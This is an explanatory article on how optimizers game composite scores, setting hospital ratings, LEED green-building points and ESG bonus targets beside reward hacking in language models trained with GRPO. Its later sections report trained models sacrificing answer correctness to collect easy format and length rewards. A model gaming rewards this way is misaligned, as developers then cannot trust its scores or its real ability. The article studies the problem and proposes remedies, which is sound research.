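# How optimizers game composite scores built from several separately measured goals

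## What a composite score is and who optimizes it

A composite score is one number that represents several goals, called its components (other writers say sub-scores or indicators). Each component is measured separately, and a formula called the aggregation rule combines the measurements into a total that can rank hospitals, schools, banks or countries. An OECD working paper, *Composite Indicators of Country Performance*, says such scores make large amounts of information easy to understand, but warns that they can mislead and are easy to manipulate.

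Institutions that depend on a composite score have a long history of finding ways to raise it while the results it is meant to measure stay the same or get worse. This is usually called gaming. Developers now train language models on scores built the same way, and when a model raises its score without serving the goal, machine-learning researchers call this reward hacking.

### Two scores with the same construction

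Suppose a developer wants a language model to get better at mathematics. Correct answers matter most, so correctness is the primary component. But the developer also wants the answer in a place where a checking program can find it, and does not want to pay for pages of reasoning about a simple sum, so they add format and length as auxiliary components. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) uses this three-part reward. The first term depends on whether a program finds the final answer correct, the second rewards the prescribed layout, and the third is highest when the response hits a target length and decreases as the response gets longer or shorter than that.

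The other score rates American hospitals. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance for older people, gives each eligible hospital one to five stars. CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026) describes the method in nine steps, but its core is the same five operations that produce the mathematics reward: measuring each goal, putting the measurements on a common scale, weighting them, combining them, and attaching a payoff to the result.

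Measuring the model is fairly simple because a program can compare its answer with the reference and count its tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. For hospitals, CMS uses 52 measures, from death rates to patient surveys.

These quantities have no common unit, so the second operation puts them on a common scale. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026), every component runs from 0 to 1. Correctness and format are each either 0 or 1. The length component is 1 up to a lower threshold and 0 beyond an upper one. Between the thresholds, it is 1 minus the square of the fraction of the gap the response has covered. If the thresholds were 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, a 2,500-token response would be halfway across the gap and earn 0.75. CMS instead standardizes each hospital measure, which also accounts for higher numbers being better on some measures and worse on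 others.

The next step is setting the weights, which a developer does by judgment and experiment and CMS does as policy. CMS sorts the 52 measures into five groups and gives 22% each to mortality, safety of care, readmission and patient experience, and 12% to timely and effective care. It averages the measures within each group, then averages across the groups using these weights. In the mathematics case, the scores are simply added.

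The score has different consequences for the hospital and the language model. CMS compares each hospital with others that report on a similar number of groups, and a clustering algorithm sorts the totals into five bands, which become the stars. Since 2026, a patient safety rule can limit a hospital to four stars. In 2026, 3,203 hospitals received a rating. Medicare's *Overall star rating for hospitals* suggests that patients use the stars when comparing hospitals, so a hospital can gain reputation and perhaps more patients. The language model's score determines how the developer's software changes the model during training.

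### The weighted sum and what it discards

Both scores rest on the same aggregation rule. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the component values and w₁, w₂ and so on their weights, the weighted sum is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, or S = Σ wᵢxᵢ for short.

If the mathematics components (correctness, format, length) each have a weight of one third, a correct answer that is badly laid out and far too long has the profile (1, 0, 0) and scores one third. A wrong answer that is perfectly laid out but too long has the profile (0, 1, 0) and also scores one third, so the two can't be distinguished by their totals.

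Raising the weight on correctness only changes which answers tie. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the correct but sprawling answer ties with (0, 1, 1), a wrong answer that is tidy and short. These ties result from compensation, where a gain on one component makes up for a loss on another. In the hospital rating, losing one point on the mortality group score and gaining one on patient experience leaves the total unchanged. To make up the same loss through timely and effective care, a hospital would need to gain about 1.8 points, because that group has a smaller weight. If a hospital has no safety measures, the other weights grow in proportion, to about 28% and 15%, and the total does not measure safety.

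Anyone with more than one goal has to accept some rate of exchange between them, so compensation is not a mistake in itself, and a weighted sum at least makes that rate explicit. The problem is that the rate stays the same however bad the weak component becomes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives a practitioner's example of a reward that "describes a good agent without requiring one". The reward added points for correctness and grounding and subtracted points for cost, redundancy and bad actions, and each term counted whether or not the answer was right.

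Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) hypothesize in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the same loss occurs in every method that reduces human aims to a single evaluation. A flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score, and training then does not favour the proof. Their hypothesis covers far more than weighted sums, which are the case where one can write down in advance exactly which behaviours will tie.

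### How training raises a score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a question, which is why researchers call a model in training a policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces some responses, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This works even if the policy has no access to the scoring formula and doesn't understand its purpose, as long as some responses score better than others.

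A common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It samples several responses to one prompt and compares each with the rest of the group. The comparison yields a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of a group of four responses with rewards of 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.415.

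| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.375 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.0 | −0.625 | −1.51 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.30 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.375 | 0.90 |

Training raises the probability of A and D, lowers B's sharply and lowers C's slightly. But if C's score of 0.5 comes from the composite with weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, C could be a correct but disorganized answer or a wrong but well-organized one. Training lowers its probability by the same amount in either case.

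A response's advantage depends on the other scores in its group as much as on its own. On a harder problem, all four responses in a group might be wrong. If three score 0 and the fourth scores 0.5 for being neat and short, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.217. The neat wrong answer then has an advantage of 1.73, nearly twice that of the fully correct answers in the table.

Dividing by the standard deviation also loses information. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that the usual practice is to add up all the rewards and then apply GRPO to the sum. They consider two responses and two yes-or-no rewards. If one response earns nothing and the other satisfies one goal, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the other response satisfies both goals, so it isn't reinforced any more strongly for meeting the second goal.

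Composite rewards can still work. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero on accuracy and format, weighted equally. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 16 responses to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million scored responses. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so the easier format component did not displace the accuracy component.

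### Rubrics and judges

Unlike mathematics problems, requests for medical advice have no answer key. For such tasks, developers write a rubric, which is a checklist of weighted criteria specific to the prompt, and a second language model, called the judge or verifier, checks the response against it. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), the judge receives the user's request, the response and a single criterion, and the software reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the judge's next word. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) distinguishes two ways to compute a reward from a rubric. Under explicit aggregation, the judge evaluates each criterion separately and a formula adds up the weighted results. Under implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole rubric and returns one number, so how the criteria are combined depends on the judge.

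Even explicit formulas can score the same response differently. Imagine a rubric for a question about chest pain: 5 points for urging the user to seek emergency care, 2 for explaining why, 1 for plain language, and −2 for recommending an unproven remedy. A response explains clearly and recommends no remedy, but never mentions emergency care. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) awards points for faults avoided, so the response earns 5 points out of 10, or 0.5. The formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) only deducts points for faults committed, so the response earns 3 out of 8, or 0.375. An empty response would score 0.2 under the first formula because it recommends no unproven remedy.

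### Trade-offs, gaming and false reports

A component score can fall even when no one is gaming the composite. DeepSeek's engineers noticed that their model mixed languages while reasoning, so they added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. When they tested this on a smaller model, its reasoning stayed in one language, its mathematics results held roughly steady and its coding results fell a little. They knowingly accepted that small loss in exchange for readable reasoning. Composite scores exist to make such trades, and a trade is acceptable if the people who set the goals would still agree to it after seeing the result.

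Gaming by changed effort fails that test because the work does change, toward what the score counts and away from what it is meant to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings. They didn't need to falsify any figures because the rejections were real. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model that solved a remainder problem correctly in 205 tokens after training on correctness alone, but gave a wrong answer in eight tokens after training on correctness and brevity.

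False reporting changes the measurement without changing the work. For example, a hospital could record a complication under a harmless code. The closest equivalent in machine learning is reward tampering, in which a system corrupts the process that produces its reward, for instance a sensor or a stored value. Skalse and colleagues regard the border between tampering and other gaming as imprecise. It is even less clear for language models, because the text a model writes is both its work and the evidence of that work. For example, when DeepSeek trained a language model against a learned model of helpfulness, the reward kept rising while results on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. The two curves are not enough to tell whether the language model had shifted its effort or had only learned to look helpful.

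### When a score is hackable

To call something gaming is to make a claim about the true goal, and Skalse and colleagues gave that claim an exact form. Let J_score(π) be the average score that a policy π earns, and J_true(π) the average of what its designers actually want. The score is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_score(π) < J_score(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, the score and the true goal rank the two policies in opposite orders.

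Their example is a robot that cleans three rooms, whose score is in effect a weighted sum of three components. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth 1 to the owner. A score that counts only the attic and bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking of two cleaning plans. A score that counts only the attic can reverse it, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Wrong weights can also reverse a ranking, even when the score counts every room. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, weighting them equally causes no reversals. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, equal weights rank cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, although the attic and bedroom are worth just 2.5 together.

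The mathematics reward is hackable in the same sense. With weights of 0.5 for correctness and 0.25 each for tidiness and brevity, a policy that is right 40% of the time, always tidy and always too long averages 0.45. A policy that gives short, tidy guesses scores higher, averaging 0.525, even though it is right only 5% of the time.

Unlike the robot, which either cleans a room or does not, a language model chooses its responses at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that when all such random policies are allowed, a score is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true goal does, or if one of the two is constant. Practically every composite in use is therefore hackable. The definition is a weak guide to practice because it establishes that a reversal exists somewhere, but not whether training will reach it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticizes the definition for including scores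 that were never reasonable stand-ins for the goal, and for not saying how low the true reward must fall before the word hacking applies. Li and colleagues narrow the definition differently, by asking whether some policy serves the true goal better than the one that maximizes the composite. Their version is more useful to a developer, since training pushes the model toward that maximum.

Hospitals, banks, insurers and schools have produced such reversals for decades, and researchers have documented many of them in detail. Experiments on language models with several rewards are much newer, mostly from 2025 and 2026. There is some reason to expect the record of scored institutions to predict what trained policies do, because two profiles that tie under a formula tie for anyone scored by it. But the optimizers work differently. A hospital manager can read the formula, worry about an auditor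 and move a budget once a year, whereas GRPO can only raise or lower the probability of responses that a policy has already produced, and it does so millions of times.

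## Why effort goes to the cheapest points

An economic model can tell a designer which component of a hackable score will suffer. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) considered an employer who pays a worker to do several tasks, or one task with several sides to it. Pay in such a job makes people work harder, but it also shifts their attention from one duty to another. One of the paper's examples was a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to drill the basic skills on the test.

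### The multitask model

In the model, a worker decides how much effort to put into each task. Effort has a personal cost, and pay rises in proportion to measured results. The worker adds effort to each task until the extra pay for a little more equals the extra cost. This condition determines how an optimizer divides its effort under a weighted sum.

Let eᵢ be the effort spent on component i, mᵢ the amount by which one unit of effort raises that component, and wᵢ its weight. A unit of effort then adds wᵢmᵢ points to the composite, and this product is the component's return. In the simplest case each component has a separate cost of ½cᵢeᵢ², where a larger cᵢ means that effort becomes expensive faster. The optimizer maximizes

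Σ (wᵢmᵢeᵢ − ½cᵢeᵢ²).

The condition becomes wᵢmᵢ = cᵢeᵢ, which gives

eᵢ = wᵢmᵢ / cᵢ.

Every component gets some effort here, and doubling a component's weight doubles the effort it gets. But effort also depends on the two other quantities in the formula, so a component that matters a great deal to the designer can still get little effort if it is slow to improve.

The outcome is more extreme when efforts are perfect substitutes, meaning that the cost depends only on total effort. Moving effort from a component with a low return to one with a high return then raises the score without changing the cost, so all the effort goes to the component with the largest wᵢmᵢ. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive most of their results from this case.

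A language model doesn't get tired, so it is not obvious what effort means for one. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI and treats effort as computation, which is always finite. It assumes only that a model behaves as if it planned a computation budget, not that it literally does so. This definition of effort fits the tradeoff between correctness and brevity well, since reasoning through a problem uses tokens that a brevity reward discourages. It fits format poorly, because writing a pair of tags takes almost no computation. Format probably competes for the training signal instead. GRPO rescales the rewards in each group to the same spread, so differences in format take up part of a signal that could have separated right answers from wrong ones. On that reading, mᵢ is how fast training can raise a component, which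 depends on how often the policy already produces responses that earn it.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer weights correctness at 0.6 and format and brevity at 0.2 each. A unit of effort can raise correctness by 0.1, format by 0.5 or brevity by 0.4.

| Component | Weight | Gain per unit of effort | Return in composite points | Units needed to go from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 10 |
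| Format | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Brevity | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 2.5 |

The optimizer puts effort into format first, even though format has only a third of correctness's weight. When efforts on different components are perfect substitutes, correctness gets none. If each component kept the same cᵢ but had its own quadratic cost, correctness would get a quarter of the effort.

The developer might respond by raising the weight on correctness. If that weight is w and the other two components share the rest equally, correctness has a return of 0.1w and format has a return of 0.5 × (1 − w)/2. Correctness comes first only when

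0.1w > 0.25(1 − w), or w > 0.714.

A correctness weight of 0.6 is a clear majority but still well short of the 0.714 threshold. Above that threshold, all the effort moves to correctness and format gets none, so the two are still not balanced. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) describe a related limit: when a reward can refer only to coarse features of an output, there are outputs that no reward function will elicit.

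*Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained to write programs that solve optimization problems. The developers rewarded valid format and correct answers, with weights that added up to 1. Performance fell to 48.5% when format had a weight of 0.5. The developers reported that the model was earning the format reward by writing simple code that ran, instead of doing the reasoning that a correct answer required.

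The same returns show which component a policy can cut with the smallest loss to its composite score. Suppose the policy puts effort into all three components and needs to free one unit. Taking it from format lowers the composite by 0.10 points, from brevity by 0.08, and from correctness by only 0.06. If the policy moves a unit from correctness to format, the composite rises by 0.04 while correctness falls by 0.1. The weights may look safe because giving up correctness altogether would lose 0.6 points, more than giving up any other component. But it would also free ten units of effort, and an optimizer that can gain more than 0.6 points by using them elsewhere ends up with a higher composite.

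### Why a full component may keep its effort

A response can't be more than perfectly formatted, though the example so far assumes that format can improve without limit. Once the format score reaches its maximum, more effort on it doesn't raise the total score. The optimizer should then raise brevity to its maximum and put the remaining effort into correctness. With ten units of effort in total, 2 go to format, 2.5 to brevity and 5.5 to correctness. The policy gets 55% of its answers right and scores 0.73. Putting all ten units into correctness would get every answer right but score only 0.6, so optimizing the score still loses correct answers, though far fewer than before.

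GRPO stops directing effort to a component once every response in the group earns the full score on it. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves that when every response earns the same auxiliary reward, the advantages are exactly those that correctness alone would give. The constant raises each reward and the group mean by the same amount, so it cancels when the mean is subtracted, and it leaves the standard deviation unchanged.

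The proof doesn't cover a component that is close to its maximum score but hasn't reached it. In a group of eight wrong answers, seven tidy and one untidy, the format score averages 87.5%, but format is still the only thing that distinguishes the responses. The untidy one gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets 0.38. A smaller format weight wouldn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. As Li and colleagues point out, this happens on hard prompts where no response in the group is correct, which are where the policy has most left to learn.

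*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* proposes discounting each component's weight as its score approaches the maximum. The method standardizes each component separately and multiplies its weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the fraction of the possible reward that the current batch earns and γ sets the strength of the discount. If s is 0.95 for format and 0.40 for correctness, with equal weights and γ = 1, correctness counts twelve times as much as format. In mathematics tests, adding the discount improved correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons, by up to 5% on AIME 2024. Each configuration was trained only once, so some of the smaller differences could be noise. The method also assumes that a low score means there is room to improve, which isn't true of a component that the model cannot raise.

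Some components never level off. If a length reward keeps rising as responses get shorter, the optimizer can keep gaining score by cutting text until the response is empty.

The order in which components improve also matters. Liu and colleagues found that, unless they made the length reward conditional, training pushed it up aggressively at the start and correctness dropped sharply. In the worked example, effort can return to correctness at any time, but a trained policy might not be able to go back, because by the time its answers are short enough it may have stopped producing the long solutions that GRPO would need to reinforce. Li and colleagues prove that in a simplified two-reward case, discussed in the next section, GRPO settles on the easier reward wherever it starts.

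Training can even make a correct answer less likely. *GDEPO* (2026) shows that the other components of a composite reward can give a correct response a negative advantage. For example, if correctness, brevity and tidiness have equal weight, a correct but long and untidy answer gets the lowest score in a group where all the other answers are wrong but short and tidy.

### Goals that the score omits

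Correctness at least earned some points in these examples. A goal that is missing from the score has a weight of zero, so improving it adds no points, however easy it is to improve.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. The attributes draw on shared, limited resources, and a robot optimizes a score that includes only some of these attributes. The paper proves that if the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the score. The score would then rise, so the optimization could not yet have converged.

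One example is a system that recommends content. Its designer values the total of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and well-being of the community. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, for a total of 16, and the designer scores it only on revenue and engagement. If the two omitted attributes decline together, all four reach 5 at some point, giving the highest possible total of 20. Optimization continues past that point because the score can still rise. If the minimum value is zero, the system ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and zero for the other two. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start, even though the score rose throughout.

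Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that reaching the minimum isn't always a disaster. The loss can be arbitrarily large only if two conditions hold. First, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, the set of feasible states above any given level of utility must be compact, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds, for example, when utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms, each attribute always uses at least some minimum of resources per unit, and the benefit per unit of resources shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows.

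The theorem depends on the omitted goals needing some of the same resources as the scored goals. Otherwise, optimizing the score does not push them down. It also assumes that optimization runs to completion, whereas a training run stops after some number of steps. For a language model, then, the theorem is better evidence about which way an omitted quality will move than about how far.

Wang and Huang reach a milder conclusion because their agent keeps some of the designer's values. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the score drives the agent's behaviour. If the designer gives an unscored goal a weight of wᵢ, the agent gives it (1 − λ)wᵢ, which is a fifth of the designer's weight when λ = 0.8. The agent puts no more effort into such goals than the designer would want, and usually less. It can abandon some of them entirely unless the first bit of effort on each is extremely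 productive. It neglects them less when the same effort improves several goals, as when careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as models gain tools. Any two tools can interact, so ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. If a fixed share of pairs adds a new way for the work to be good or bad, the number of things to test grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. A developer whose testing budget grows more slowly than that will cover a shrinking fraction of them. The argument depends mostly on the assumption of a fixed share, and the paper reports no experiments.

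One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive is to forbid the robot to change the attributes that the score omits. Any rise in the score is then a real gain, provided the score reflects how the person values the attributes it includes. They concede that this is hard to build because the list of attributes to leave alone is long and partly unknown.

The other remedy is to revise the score regularly. In the worst case this also fails, because a robot could destroy an unscored attribute for a tiny gain before the first review, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The remedy therefore assumes that the robot wastes nothing and lowers an unscored attribute only as far as it must to raise the scored ones. The person should then score the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources, and change the selection as conditions change. Each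 step is an improvement if the robot moves slowly enough between reviews. DeepSeek informally revised its score in this way when it added a reward to discourage language mixing.

Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. At each review, the person scores only the attributes with the highest and lowest marginal value, and the robot holds the rest fixed. Under standard assumptions about the shapes of the utility and resource functions, this process converges to the best possible state.

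### The case for weak incentives

Holmstrom and Milgrom had a different answer to the same problem, which was to reward the measurable task less. Suppose an employer can measure one task but not another, and ignore the cost of exposing the worker to risk. If effort on the measured task is worth b₁ per unit, effort on the unmeasured task is worth b₂, and each unit of the first displaces d units of the second, their formula for the best rate of pay reduces to

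pay rate = b₁ − d × b₂.

When both tasks are worth 1 and each unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, the employer should pay half of what the measured work is worth. If the unmeasured task is worth 2 instead, the best rate is zero. If the tasks help each other, d is negative and the employer should pay more than b₁, the value of the measured work.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's extreme example, a homeowner hires a building contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. Any bonus for punctuality draws all of the contractor's effort to punctuality. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed payment is best, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. They assume that people will do a certain amount of work without any bonus and don't much mind how they divide it, so a contractor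 on a fixed payment is willing to divide that work as the homeowner asks.

They see the same logic in fast-food chains. Franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, whereas managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. Franchisees also own the restaurant's long-term value, so they have reason to protect it, but a manager on a strong sales bonus might neglect it. The pattern fits the theory, though it doesn't rule out other explanations.

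*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the argument to AI rewards. A designer can easily reward a self-driving car for speed, but not for accommodating other drivers. The designer may do better by rewarding speed less strongly than the measurements would allow, and sometimes by not rewarding an easily measured outcome at all.

It is less clear what a weak incentive would be in training. Multiplying every reward by 0.1 has no effect under GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks by the same factor. Lowering the weight of the easy components is closer to what Holmstrom and Milgrom meant, but it is unreliable. In one experiment on a small model, Li and colleagues tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5, and the auxiliary behaviour took over at every weight, though later at the smaller ones.

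If lower weights delay the damage from gaming, a developer could stop training before it occurs. This might work, since in the recommender example the designer's total rises before it falls. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the composite keeps rising after the designer's total peaks. The developer would have to track correctness separately, and an omitted goal may have no measure to track.

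Developers can also penalize the policy for moving away from the starting model, often by adding a term to GRPO that grows as the policy's probabilities diverge from that model's. The starting model already writes readable sentences and shows some of its reasoning without being rewarded for it, and the penalty discourages the policy from losing those habits. Li and colleagues have some indirect evidence for this approach. They trained models on one reward at a time and found that auxiliary rewards moved them 2.8 to 23 times as far per token as correctness did on mathematics. A penalty applied to each token should therefore discourage the shortcuts more than it discourages learning to solve problems. But they measured that distance for another purpose and did not test such a penalty.

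Earlier work shows that the penalty alone fails when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few responses are overrated by enormous amounts. A policy can then gain a lot of reward by shifting a little probability toward those responses. Components that run from 0 to 1 can't be overrated by that much, so this problem applies more to learned reward models with no upper limit.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a very capable system with a fixed and slightly wrong objective. It shows that, under certain conditions, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. As with early stopping, the benefit depends on finding that amount.

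All of these methods also slow learning on the primary component. That is acceptable when nobody can measure the important goal, which is the case Holmstrom and Milgrom analysed. It is harder to justify in mathematics, where a program can check correctness and the problem comes from the other rewards, which are easier to earn.

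## Giving up the hard component to collect the easy ones

A builder who wants an office tower certified as green under LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design) faces much the same choice as the optimizer in the worked example, but spends construction money instead of effort. The U.S. Green Building Council, a non-profit, awards the certification. USA Today's *In U.S. building industry, is it too easy to be green?* (2013) reports that a new commercial building at the time had to meet some minimum standards and earn 40 of 100 possible points. Its designers chose from roughly 50 options, and a point counted the same whatever it cost. Certification could bring tax breaks and higher rents, and Matisoff (2015) found that LEED builders were strongly interested in its marketing value.

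### Cheap points for green buildings

USA Today went through the records of 7,100 certified commercial buildings to see which points they had earned.

| Option | Share of buildings that earned it |
|---|---|
| A LEED expert on the design team | 99.7% |
| Building materials with recycled content | 91% |
| Measuring the building's actual energy use | 23% |
| Generating renewable energy | 14% |
| Major water savings, such as treating sewage on site | 12% |

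The most popular LEED option had no direct environmental benefit. A user's guide to LEED classed 32 of the 40 points that a downtown office needed as easy or inexpensive. HPAC's trade article *Achieving Low Cost LEED Projects* says that some owners and designers learned which points cost least by studying the system, and others by trial and error.

The 7,100 records show that most builders reached certification without the expensive options, but they cover only about half of the 13,500 commercial buildings that the council had certified. An office could earn the 32 easy points, but the average office may have earned fewer. The records also don't show what builders would have done without LEED, so they can't establish that any builder installed a bicycle rack instead of a solar panel.

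A cheap point reflects a real improvement when the measure has a benefit and the builder would not have taken it anyway. Low-emitting paint added little cost and reduced indoor pollution, and LEED helped to spread its use. The point for recycled content often fails the second test, because builders could earn it with ordinary structural steel and concrete. The Palazzo, a casino hotel in Las Vegas, got credit for landscaping without grass, although local law already prohibited grass. It finished two points above the minimum for a $27 million tax break.

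Rob Watson, who led the writing of LEED in the 1990s, told USA Today that the easy points were deliberate. He wanted builders who were six or seven points short to feel that certification was within reach. If the easy points drew in builders who then also saved energy, those points did some good beyond their own environmental value.

The evidence on energy is mixed. A council-funded study of 121 certified buildings found that they used 24% less energy on average than conventional offices, though about a third used more. It covered only buildings whose owners volunteered their data. In a study of 11 certified Navy buildings, four used more energy than an uncertified counterpart, and savings had little relation to the number of points. Scoring each measure separately can also miss how one measure affects another. An architect in Scientific American's *LEED Compliance Not Required for Designing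 Green Buildings* points out that LEED rewards daylight for saving electric light, although more sun may increase the need for air conditioning.

The council gave energy more weight in 2009, with up to 19 points for low projected use. But it awarded the points before anyone moved in, using computer models that predict actual consumption poorly.

### Bonuses with one easy part

Many companies pay executives an annual bonus based on both financial targets and environmental, social and governance (ESG) targets, such as lower emissions or fewer injuries. In *ESG Overperformance?*, Badawi and Bartlett (2024) collected the results that large American companies in the S&P 500 reported in their 2023 shareholder filings.

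| Result for the annual bonus | ESG targets (247 firms) | Financial targets (479 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Met or exceeded all | 188 (76%) | 212 (44%) |
| Missed some | 53 (21%) | 160 (33%) |
| Missed all | 6 (2%) | 107 (22%) |

The paper's introduction gives different counts for the financial targets, but only the counts in its results section match the reported percentages. A difference in the number of targets per firm is unlikely to explain the gap. If firms had more ESG targets than financial ones, they would miss all their ESG targets less often, but they would also find it harder to meet all of them. Yet firms met all their ESG targets far more often than all their financial ones.

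Either the companies performed very well or the targets were easy. Badawi and Bartlett favour the second explanation. Meeting every ESG target was not significantly associated with a firm's ESG ratings from three agencies, before or afterwards, but it was associated with more shareholder votes against executive pay. Of the 59 firms that missed at least one target, over a third missed one for worker safety, usually based on injury rates that firms must report to the government. Executives have less room to arrange an easy target when outsiders can check it. But the ratings may be poor measures, as Badawi and Bartlett concede, and safety targets may just be harder to meet.

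*'Easy' carbon targets keep executive pay high* (Hinks, 2023) reports on a study of 50 of the largest European companies, which also suggested that many executives collected payouts for carbon targets despite inadequate progress on emissions. However, *Implicit versus Explicit Contracting in Executive Compensation for Environmental and Social Performance* (Michaely, 2024) finds that explicit targets are associated with better results where performance can be measured precisely, as with emissions. A target that executives usually hit may therefore still have changed what the company did.

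Executive bonuses are weaker evidence than LEED that anyone gives up the hard component. If ESG targets carry 15% of a bonus, about the average, an executive who meets them and misses everything else still collects that 15%. But the ESG part of the annual bonus affected only about 2.5% of a chief executive's total pay, which is little reason to neglect profits. In Europe, ESG targets make up less than 5% of performance-linked pay on average, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are ESG Metrics in Executive Compensation All Hat and No Cattle?* (2024). These shares may understate the effect of ESG targets. *The Hidden Trade-Off* (2025), which uses data on more than 5,500 American executives, finds that ESG goals change an executive's other incentives and rarely just add to them.

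### A reward that rose while accuracy fell

Researchers can observe this exchange while a language model is being trained. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on 10,000 mathematics problems. They added together three rewards, each worth up to 1. The accuracy reward depended on the final answer. The format reward required a marked block of reasoning followed by a marked answer. The length reward gave full credit up to 2,800 tokens and fell to zero at 3,000, where the software cut the response off.

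Between training steps 35 and 40, the average reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy, the hard component, fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Subtracting accuracy from the reward leaves the combined score for format and length, which rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2. The 0.696-point gain on these easy components outweighed the 0.168-point loss in accuracy.

Responses also became much shorter, although this reward gave a 300-token response as much credit as a 2,700-token one. A likely reason is that long attempts put both easy components at risk. A response that hit the token limit lost its length credit, and also its format credit because it never reached the closing tag. On AIME problems, the untrained model earned only 26% of the length credit and 9% of the format credit.

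Suppose a response earns two points for finishing and a third if its answer is right, but nothing if the software cuts it off. A short guess that always finishes and is right 5% of the time averages 2.05 points. A long attempt that is right half the time when it finishes averages 2.5 points if it always finishes, but it averages less than the guess if it finishes less than 82% of the time.

Recovery is hard because GRPO needs correct responses to reinforce. If all problems were equally difficult, a drop in accuracy from 0.258 to 0.090 would reduce the chance that a group of eight responses includes at least one correct one from 91% to 53%. Real problems vary in difficulty, so correct answers to the hard ones almost disappear. When a correct answer does appear among tidy wrong ones, GRPO reinforces it strongly, but by then it is probably a short answer to an easy problem or a lucky guess rather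 than a long solution.

After training, the model still solved 72.0% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, down from 86.4%. On AIME, where long reasoning matters more, its accuracy fell from 26.0% to 6.8%.

### Weights that follow the weakest component

Yuan and colleagues responded by changing the weights during training. Their software keeps a running mean m and standard deviation s for each component, along with the latest change in the mean, Δ. It then computes a priority for each component:

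priority = softplus(5(m̄ − m)) × (1 + s/m) × softplus(−5Δ)

Here m̄ is the average of the components' means, and softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth function that is near zero for very negative x and close to x for large positive x. The first factor is large for a component that lags behind the others, the second for one that is unstable, and the third for one that is stagnant or getting worse. The software rescales the priorities so that the weights average 1.

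For example, suppose accuracy averages 0.25, format and length each average 0.95, and all three averages are steady. If every component is either 0 or 1, accuracy gets a weight of about 2.7 and the others about 0.14 each. A wrong answer with the right format and an acceptable length then earns 0.27 instead of 2, and a correct answer that fails the format and length checks earns 2.7 instead of 1.

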